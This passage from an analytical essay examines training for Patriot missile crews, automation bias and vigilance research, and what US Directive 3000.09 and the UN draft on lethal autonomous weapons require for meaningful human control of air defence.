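In their 2006 report, Hawley and colleagues use Jens Rasmussen's work to explain why new scenarios are only a partial solution. Once a fault enters the training programme, repetition makes it routine. Trainees come to see it as a problem the Army has found and fixed, rather than one example of the many things that could go wrong.

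Airline pilots show the same pattern. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Casner, Geven and Williams presented 18 pilots with three emergencies that they were required to practise regularly. The pilots responded well and in similar ways when the emergencies came as they did in training, but less appropriately and with wide variation when the same emergencies came unexpectedly. They had had much less practice at recognising when a response was needed than at carrying it out.

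Varied practice seems to help people cope with surprise. In *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (2018), Annemarie Landman and colleagues divided 20 pilots into two groups. One group practised in a simulator with problems that came in a predictable form, and the other practised with unpredictable and varied problems. The second group coped better with a later surprise. The trial was small, but it supports varying the fault, its timing and its surroundings between exercises. Patriot instructors would also have to include doubtful-looking tracks that turn out to be real missiles, or crews would learn that the safe answer is always to wait.

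In addition to varying the scenarios, Hawley and colleagues want the Army to teach crews how reliable the computer is, why it fails and when it is most likely to fail. An operator could then trust the computer when it reports a ballistic missile with a confirmed launch, for example, but be more suspicious of how it classifies a lone track near a route that friendly aircraft use. They acknowledge that even well-prepared operators may not be able to adjust their trust this way. They also want advanced exercises to let crews fail, because people learn from mistakes, which the Army's usual step-by-step training tries to prevent.

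### Unforeseen faults, fear and long watches

A sceptic could accept all these results and still doubt that training can prepare a crew for the events that matter most. Bainbridge pointed out that instructors cannot simulate a fault nobody has thought of. An exercise cannot make people afraid of dying, and there may be no way to teach someone to watch a screen all night when nothing is happening.

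The first of these objections is correct, but training can be useful without reproducing a particular fault. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey exposed some participants to rare failures of a computer aid during training. Those participants later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly than others did, but some still followed false advice. A crew that habitually compares a symbol with the track's speed, height and origin might catch a fault it has never seen, but only if the display shows something that conflicts with the symbol.

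Training under moderate stress seems to help people under somewhat greater stress, as it did for the student pilots who moved from a simulator to an aircraft. But nobody has shown that it helps people who believe they have seconds to live, and the trial of decisions to shoot is a reason not to assume that it does.

The doubts about vigilance are harder to answer. Drzymala and colleagues write that vigilance is not easy to train outside a deployment, because soldiers at home rarely monitor the system for long periods. On deployment they typically work for 12 to 24 hours at a time, much longer than the eight-hour shifts other researchers describe. Since attention begins to decline within half an hour, shortening these watches would probably help more than teaching soldiers to concentrate.

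There is also some evidence that practice during a watch can help. Wolfe and colleagues, who had shown that people often miss rare targets in cluttered pictures, tested several remedies in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007). The only one that worked was interrupting the search with short periods of practice in which targets were common and people learned at once whether they were right. Afterwards, the searchers remained more willing to report a target even when targets were rare again.

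Patriot crews could do something similar on a simulator during a long shift. This would be safer than inserting false tracks into the live display, where a crew might fire at an exercise target or mistake a real missile for one. But the experiment concerned people who overlooked targets. Crews that fire at false targets have the opposite problem, so their practice would need to include many tracks they should doubt.

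### What reliable organisations do between exercises

Exercises take up only a small part of a crew's time. Hawley and colleagues therefore look to what Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe call high-reliability organisations, which perform dangerous work with very few accidents. Their examples include air traffic control, nuclear submarines and the flight decks of aircraft carriers. One air traffic manager told Hawley's team that 99.9% reliability would mean several dozen noticeable incidents every working day.

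Weick and Sutcliffe describe five habits that such organisations share:

- They study near misses as signs of a fault in the whole system.
- They distrust simple explanations.
- Their leaders stay informed about what happens on the front line.
- They expect errors and train people to recover from them.
- In a crisis, the person who knows most about the problem makes the decision, whatever their rank.

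The first habit would have been especially valuable before 2003, when the Army left warnings about misclassified tracks out of its courses and procedures. If every battery had reported its false tracks and received the others' reports, crews could have learned from faults they had never encountered. The reports would also have given instructors a steady supply of new scenarios.

Deferring at times to subordinates might have helped on the Vincennes, where one officer's doubts about the track changed nothing. This habit is harder to introduce in an army than a reporting system, because it requires a captain to sometimes accept a sergeant's judgment.

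The evidence for these habits comes mainly from organisations that were already safe, so it is unclear whether an unreliable one would improve by adopting them. Scott Sagan raised further doubts in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of near-accidents with American nuclear weapons. He found that even organisations with strong reasons to be careful had hidden their mistakes or failed to learn from them, partly because people wanted to avoid blame. A Patriot crew that expected punishment for a near miss would have the same reason not to report it.

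Air traffic controllers and flight deck crews also do their real work every day, so they get constant feedback, whereas many Patriot operators never fire at anything. Weick and Sutcliffe themselves warn that people find it hard to stay wary all the time. Hawley and colleagues note that some of these organisations had to develop a culture that put them at odds with the larger institution.

### From a better test score to a better decision in combat

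Almost all the improvements in these trials appeared in tests. People made fewer mistakes in a simulator, flew a light aircraft more smoothly or felt more capable. A missile crew would have to remember its training for months, recognise that it applies and use it while frightened and tired, and the benefit could shrink at each step. Cobb and colleagues also note that crews in peacetime often do not practise tasks as difficult as those in combat, so the benefits of a course may fade before anyone needs them.

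The best-known evidence that realistic training improves combat results comes from fighter pilots. Early in the Vietnam War, the US Navy shot down about 2.4 enemy aircraft for each one it lost in air combat. In 1969, it opened the Topgun school, where pilots flew mock battles against instructors who imitated the enemy and then reviewed each fight in detail. From 1970 until the end of the American air war in 1973, its ratio was about 12.5 to one. The Air Force did not make the same change at the time, and its ratio stayed at about two to one. The Defense Science Board used this comparison in *Training Superiority and Training Surprise* (2001) to argue for better training.

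The comparison is unusually good for a wartime record because both services flew against the same enemy. But there were relatively few air battles in the later period, and the services differed in their missiles and tactics, so it is not an experiment. The ratio also counts only enemy aircraft shot down and American aircraft lost, which leaves out the times a pilot correctly held fire. A similar school for Patriot crews could greatly improve their record against ballistic missiles and have no effect on friendly fire, or even increase it if the crews learned mainly to shoot faster.

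## What training means for human control of weapons

Patriot and similar US systems must operate under positive human control, meaning that people, not the machine, decide whether to fire. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley writes that nobody has ever clearly defined the term. In his experience, developers and commanders confidently declare that a system meets the requirement even when there is little more than "a warm body" at the console.

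Hawley argues that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". Such a crew can stop the system but does not know when it should. In their Army reports, he and his colleagues hold that positive human control requires a conscious decision to fire, not just agreement with the computer's recommendation.

Two officers may press the same button but exercise different amounts of control. One has checked the track's speed, height and origin and concluded that it is a missile, while the other presses because the computer recommended it. This difference affects the outcome only when the computer is wrong.

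### How much a crew adds to the machine

Suppose Patriot labels ten friendly aircraft as hostile during a war. In automatic mode with nobody at the console, it fires at all ten. A crew can override the computer, but one that catches 10% of these errors still lets it fire at nine aircraft, and one that catches 70% lets it fire at three. Hawley's claim is therefore a matter of degree, and the share of errors a crew catches is one way to measure it.

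A crew can also do harm by hesitating over a real missile. Suppose the system correctly labels 100 incoming missiles in the same war and would destroy every one if the crew did not interfere. The table compares three invented crews with an empty control station.

| Who is at the console | Errors caught | Friendly aircraft fired at | Real missiles let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 10 | 0 |
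| Inattentive crew | 10% | 9 | 1 |
| Skilled crew | 70% | 3 | 2 |
| Hesitant crew | 70% | 3 | 30 |

Let F be the number of friendly aircraft that the system labels hostile, and c the share of them that the crew saves. Let M be the number of real missiles, and h the share that the crew lets through by refusing or waiting too long. If losing an aircraft costs A and letting a missile through costs B, the crew does more good than harm when

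F × c × A > M × h × B.

The inattentive crew saves one aircraft and lets one missile through, so if the two losses are equally bad, it does no better than an empty control station. The skilled crew saves seven aircraft and lets two missiles through, which is worthwhile unless letting a missile through is more than 3.5 times as bad as losing an aircraft. The hesitant crew also saves seven aircraft, but it is worthwhile only if losing an aircraft is more than about 4.3 times as bad as letting a missile through.

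Counting friendly-fire incidents would not distinguish skilled crews from hesitant ones. An army that judged its training by that count could teach crews to doubt everything and mistakenly conclude that their judgment had improved.

The balance also depends on the war. When Iran attacked Al Udeid in 2025, Qatar had closed its airspace, so F was close to zero and a crew could do little good by refusing to fire. In Iraq in 2003, there were few missiles and thousands of friendly flights, and a sceptical crew would have been much more valuable.

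The catch rate and the researchers' definition do not always give the same result. The crew that shot down the British Tornado challenged the track before firing, so they may well have made a conscious decision, but it was wrong. A definition that required only a conscious decision would count that as control, so it must also require that the crew have the knowledge and information to decide well.

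Hawley writes that he is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for supervising such a system. If the only sign of inadequate training is that a crew failed to stop a mistake, his claim is true by definition. An army could make the claim testable by setting minimum standards in advance, both for catching errors and for engaging real missiles in time.

### Has practice lowered the standard?

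In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), the international relations scholars Bode and Watts argue that weak control of this kind has become normal. They catalogued the automated and autonomous features of 28 air defence systems from around the world and studied how people and machines worked together in four systems that had shot down the wrong aircraft. One was Patriot, and the others were involved in the losses of Iran Air Flight 655, Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in 2020.

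They call human control of these systems "meaningless" in two senses. At the moment of firing, the system is too fast and its work too complex for operators to deliberate. Over the years, designers have also handed one task after another to the machine, leaving people with "minimal but impossibly complex roles".

Bode and Watts think that militaries have come to accept this reduced role as appropriate without stating or debating it. At least 89 militaries use air defence systems, so this unspoken norm could spread widely. It could also weaken a future treaty that requires meaningful human control. If diplomats took existing air defence as an example of such control, the treaty would approve the arrangement that failed in these four cases.

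They set out three conditions for an operator to have meaningful control. The operator must understand how the system selects targets, including its known weaknesses, must understand the situation, and must be able to scrutinise the machine's decisions instead of trusting it too much. They argue that stringent training is necessary for this but "is not a panacea".

The catalogue is good evidence that automation is widespread in air defence, but it cannot show how well crews control the weapons. It lists what the systems can do but doesn't record which mode a unit uses or how often its operators refuse to fire. Bode and Watts recommend that states disclose how they operate these systems in specific situations, which suggests that much of this information isn't public.

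The four detailed cases are all failures, so they show how control can break down but not how often it does.

The claim that human control has declined needs evidence from more than one date, and control of Patriot has not changed steadily in one direction. The Army at first told units not to use automatic mode, then used it against Scuds in 1991. After the F/A-18 shootdown in 2003, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, and Hawley reports that the Air Force still held that authority in 2017. Patriot had an automatic mode throughout, so a comparison of its features would not show these changes. Bode and Watts acknowledge that failures have led to some tactical changes but think militaries have not seriously reconsidered how much to automate.

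An unspoken norm is also hard to test, because officials who say nothing about a practice may accept it or may not have thought about it. Interviews with the people who write requirements for new systems could help show which. A decline would be easier to show if those officials had rejected a design in the 1980s because it left the operator too little to do, and later accepted a similar one.

### What the US directive requires of training

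The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon first issued it in 2012 and, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), last updated it in January 2023. The updated version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The policy aims to reduce failures that lead to unintended engagements, which would include attacks on friendly aircraft.

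The armed services must establish training, tactics and procedures for each system, and review them periodically, so that operators and commanders understand what the automation can and cannot do in realistic conditions. The console must also be easy for trained operators to understand.

These duties cover the right subjects, but the policy sets no minimum length of training, no passing score for operators and no minimum share of the computer's errors that they must catch. A service could comply by giving every soldier an approved course and reviewing the course from time to time. The policy does require realistic operational testing. In such tests, the Pentagon's evaluators repeatedly found Patriot crews unprepared for complex engagements, but testing the system does not certify each crew that later operates it.

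Some autonomous weapons need a special review by senior officials, who must confirm before fielding that adequate training is available. The directive exempts certain operator-supervised weapons that defend a base or vehicle against very fast or very large attacks. Patriot's automatic mode seems to fit this exemption when it protects a base from missiles. If so, senior officials do not have to confirm that adequate training is available for Patriot, one of the systems with the best-documented training problems.

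The directive may soon change or may already have changed. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 that gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the directive and required yearly reviews after that. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending. The deadline passed in early September. The Pentagon could use the yearly reviews to add a measure of crew performance, though the memorandum's stated purpose was to keep up with the capabilities of AI.

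A separate memo on defences against drones is firmer about training. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed it on 28 September 2026, and *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reported that he reissued it in November. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the Pentagon will count delivery of a system as a success only if operators can use it lawfully and safely, which requires training.

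The same memo tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment. It also sets tight deadlines for approvals, including ten days for legal reviews of weapons. These pressures could work against the principle on training, because an official can count the days until a system arrives but has no comparable figure for its crew's skill.

### What the UN draft requires

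At the United Nations, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has spent years discussing possible rules for lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The group's draft *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025 describes such a weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention in those tasks. Patriot in automatic mode appears to fit that description, although the draft leaves room to exclude some types of system.

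Under the draft, states "should" give operators and the chain of command appropriate guidance, training and instructions. The training should cover the capabilities and limitations of the weapon's autonomous functions in the circumstances where personnel expect to use them. States should also take measures against automation bias "as much as possible". In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), the campaign group Stop Killer Robots welcomed the paragraph on training and interfaces because it would help users understand the weapons. The group considers this understanding a key part of meaningful human control.

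No clause requires a state to measure whether operators have learned anything. States should test the weapons, including with realistic simulations, but a state could choose whether to include its ordinary crews in those tests or test only the equipment.

The word "should" makes these clauses recommendations. The draft uses stronger language elsewhere, such as when it prohibits weapons that nobody can use in compliance with international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. The group's 2023 report may have been firmer on training. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* summarizes it as saying that states must give operators adequate training.

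Friendly fire also falls largely outside the draft's purpose. International humanitarian law protects civilians and others who are not fighting, and an accidental attack on one's own fighter jet does not normally violate it. The draft's duty to investigate applies to incidents that may involve violations, so it would cover the attack on an airliner like Iran Air Flight 655 more clearly than the attack on the Tornado. An army could comply fully without ever reporting how often its crews nearly shot down their own side.

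AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries agreed on a later text in September 2026. Negotiators had dropped a requirement that a person verify AI-selected targets before a strike, according to UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, which relayed a Washington Post report. The negotiators may also have reworded the clauses on training. Without the verification requirement, more depends on how states interpret human judgment and control.

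In November, the countries agreed to keep working on a possible accord until 2028. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that the countries left open whether any future measures would be legally binding. The talks proceed by consensus, so a single state could block a requirement to measure how well crews perform.

### Can training carry the weight?

The first argument for relying on trained crews is that people can use information the computer lacks. An officer may know that a strike mission is returning, that an aircraft has lost its transponder or that a neighbouring battery has had trouble with its radar. A crew that knows this can stop a mistake the software's designers did not anticipate. In the invented war above, replacing the inattentive crew with the skilled one saved six aircraft with no change to the equipment.

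Training can also change faster than a weapon. Hawley describes US weapons development as an "irreversible waterfall", in which officials settle the requirements early and leave most of the serious evaluation until the system is nearly complete. By then, they have little time or money to redesign it. Soldiers will therefore receive equipment with known faults, and they have to be taught to recognize them.

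Trials with pilots, police officers and naval teams suggest that preparing people for stress and surprise can improve their performance, but no trial has shown that it helps Patriot crews catch more false tracks.

Hawley's own experience also provides much of the case against relying on training. He considers reliable supervision of a complex automated system "an unreasonable performance expectation" in many respects, because people are bad at staying alert during long watches and at taking over suddenly. He places current systems in a "dangerous middle ground", where they are not reliable enough to work alone and their supervisors cannot reliably correct them. He uses the sociologist Charles Perrow's term "normal" for accidents in such systems, meaning that their design makes some failures inevitable.

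If he is right, asking for more training can become a way to blame the crew for a badly designed job. Experiments on automation bias support this concern, because experienced pilots and controllers also relied on faulty aids. A protection built into the equipment still works when the crew is tired or new, as long as nobody switches it off.

After 2003, the Army changed Patriot's controls and command arrangements. A setting called *Weapon Safe* keeps the system from firing until an operator consents. The Army also tried a larger command post, the *Fire Coordination Center*, which lets more people see the battle and question a track.

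If the account in *Patriot Wars* is correct, Weapon Safe would probably have prevented the F/A-18 shootdown, because the order to ready the launchers would not have fired a missile without a separate decision. The crew that shot down the Tornado believed the threat was real and chose to fire, so they would presumably have consented.

The setting therefore protects against a launch that nobody intended, but not against a crew that believes a false track. In the example, a crew that consented at every prompt would still let the system fire at all ten friendly aircraft, so the change from automatic to semi-automatic operation would add little human judgment.

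The Fire Coordination Center can improve the decision more directly, if the additional people have independent information. A second team looking at the same false track may only make the crew more confident in it, as happened before the loss of the F/A-18. USS Vincennes had a well-staffed control room, and its crew still convinced themselves of something false. More people help only if someone has the job of checking the evidence, has the authority to interrupt, and has practised doing so.

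A more thorough redesign would address Hawley's complaint that Patriot's automatic mode is all-or-none by letting operators adjust the engagement logic during a battle. For instance, they could let the system fire automatically at ballistic missiles from one direction while they kept control over everything else. This would make better use of a skilled crew, but it would also add settings that a hurried crew could get wrong. In the F/A-18 case, the tactical director lost track of the mode even without these extra settings.

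### Control before the battle

Another view is that people exercise most of their control before a crew sees any track. Commanders decide where to put the batteries, which routes friendly aircraft will fly, what the computer should count as a threat and when a crew may fire. They can take hours or days over these decisions and consult pilots, intelligence officers and lawyers.

Türkiye took a similar position at the UN talks in September 2026. According to an unofficial UN transcript, its delegate said that references to control and human judgment should not require "constant direct human control" over a weapon in every phase of its use. The GGE on LAWS draft also relies partly on advance planning. Under the draft, states should restrict the types of targets, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of engagements a weapon can undertake autonomously.

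The Tornado case supports this view. Narrower criteria for identifying missiles, or return routes planned around the Patriot batteries, might have kept the Patriot crew from seeing a false missile symbol.

In some versions of the invented example, planning can prevent more mistaken firings than training. If planners narrowed the criteria so that the computer mislabelled two aircraft instead of ten, even the inattentive crew would let the system fire at only 1.8 on average, compared with three for the skilled crew under the original criteria. But if the new criteria also caused the computer to miss five real missiles, planners would have to decide whether the reduction in mistaken firings was worth it.

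Relying on plans is risky because a battle may not follow them, as happened before USS Gettysburg shot down an American jet. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders introduced a precaution that itself contributed to the F/A-18 shootdown. Bode and Watts therefore consider the interaction between operator and machine at the point of use the decisive part of control, although they also consider limits on the weapon and its environment necessary.

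Commanders can also keep the decision to fire at a higher level, as the Air Force did in 2003. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to get permission. The restriction prevented further friendly fire by Patriot, but he thinks it effectively removed the system from the war. He also thinks the Americans were lucky that no more missiles came.

### When intervention makes the result worse

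In a saturation attack, requiring a careful human decision for every target can lead to deaths. Suppose 20 missiles arrive within a minute and a crew takes ten seconds to check each one. The crew can approve at most six engagements in that minute, so at least 14 missiles get through if the system may not fire without consent. In automatic mode, the system could engage all 20 if it had enough interceptors.

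Hawley accepts this argument and warns that operators can be "too closely on-the-loop", meaning that they trust the automation too little to give it the freedom it needs. For such an attack, the best training may teach crews when to leave the system alone.

Human control of an automated weapon depends mainly on the decisions to switch into and out of automatic mode. Commanders can decide to switch to automatic mode in advance if they expect an attack and can clear the sky of friendly aircraft. The decision is much harder when an attack comes while their own aircraft are flying, as over Kuwait in March 2026. Neither mode then prevents both missed missiles and friendly fire, because the crew must act quickly against missiles but cautiously around friendly aircraft.

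The argument that engagements move too fast for human judgment is strongest when many missiles arrive together. A crew unsure about a single track could spend ten seconds calling another battery, which could prevent a mistaken shootdown and, depending on the track's distance, still leave time to fire. If an army removed human judgment from every engagement because saturation attacks are too fast, it would also remove it where it could help.

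### How to separate the arguments

Past shootdowns cannot settle this dispute because they differed in training, equipment, plans and time pressure. A controlled trial could vary each of these separately. Researchers would run many crews through the same simulated air battles and record how each crew responded to false tracks and to real missiles. They would also run the battles without a crew to see what the machine would do alone.

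| Argument | What researchers would vary | Supporting result | Contrary result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control depends on trained crews | Coached practice with misleading tracks | Trained crews catch far more errors and still engage real missiles in time | They catch no more, or do so only by refusing real missiles as well |
| Equipment must do most of the work | The console, settings and command post | Ordinary crews on new equipment match highly trained crews on the old | Crews approve the same false tracks on both |
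| Planning matters most | Identification criteria, flight routes and rules for firing | So few errors reach the console that differences between crews hardly matter | Unplanned events still produce many errors, or the new rules let missiles through |
| Intervention harms fast engagements | The number of missiles per minute and the need for consent | The machine alone does better than any crew once missiles arrive close together | Crews still save friendly aircraft without letting more missiles through |

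Researchers should also test the changes together. The Weapon Safe setting might help a trained crew a great deal but do almost nothing for an inattentive one. If researchers tested it only on average crews, they could mistake the crews' lack of training for a weakness in the setting.

The trial's size would depend on how small a difference the Army wanted to detect. If one group caught 10% of false tracks and the other 70%, about a dozen false tracks per group would usually be enough to show the difference. To distinguish 60% from 70%, researchers would need about 360 per group for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, assuming that each track was an independent trial. They could show ten false tracks to each of 36 crews in each group, but the real number would be higher because decisions by the same crew tend to be similar. Even 36 crews per group would take up 72 of the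 80 certified crews in a force of 40 batteries with two crews each.

The Army could get some of this evidence more cheaply by recording every track that the computer labels hostile in the field and later finding out what each one was. However, dangerous errors might be too rare for this to give a quick answer.

Soldiers who know they are in a trial expect something to go wrong, so researchers who simulate battles would have to hide a few false tracks among many hours of normal ones. A crew could then go an entire shift without a computer error, as most crews do on deployment.
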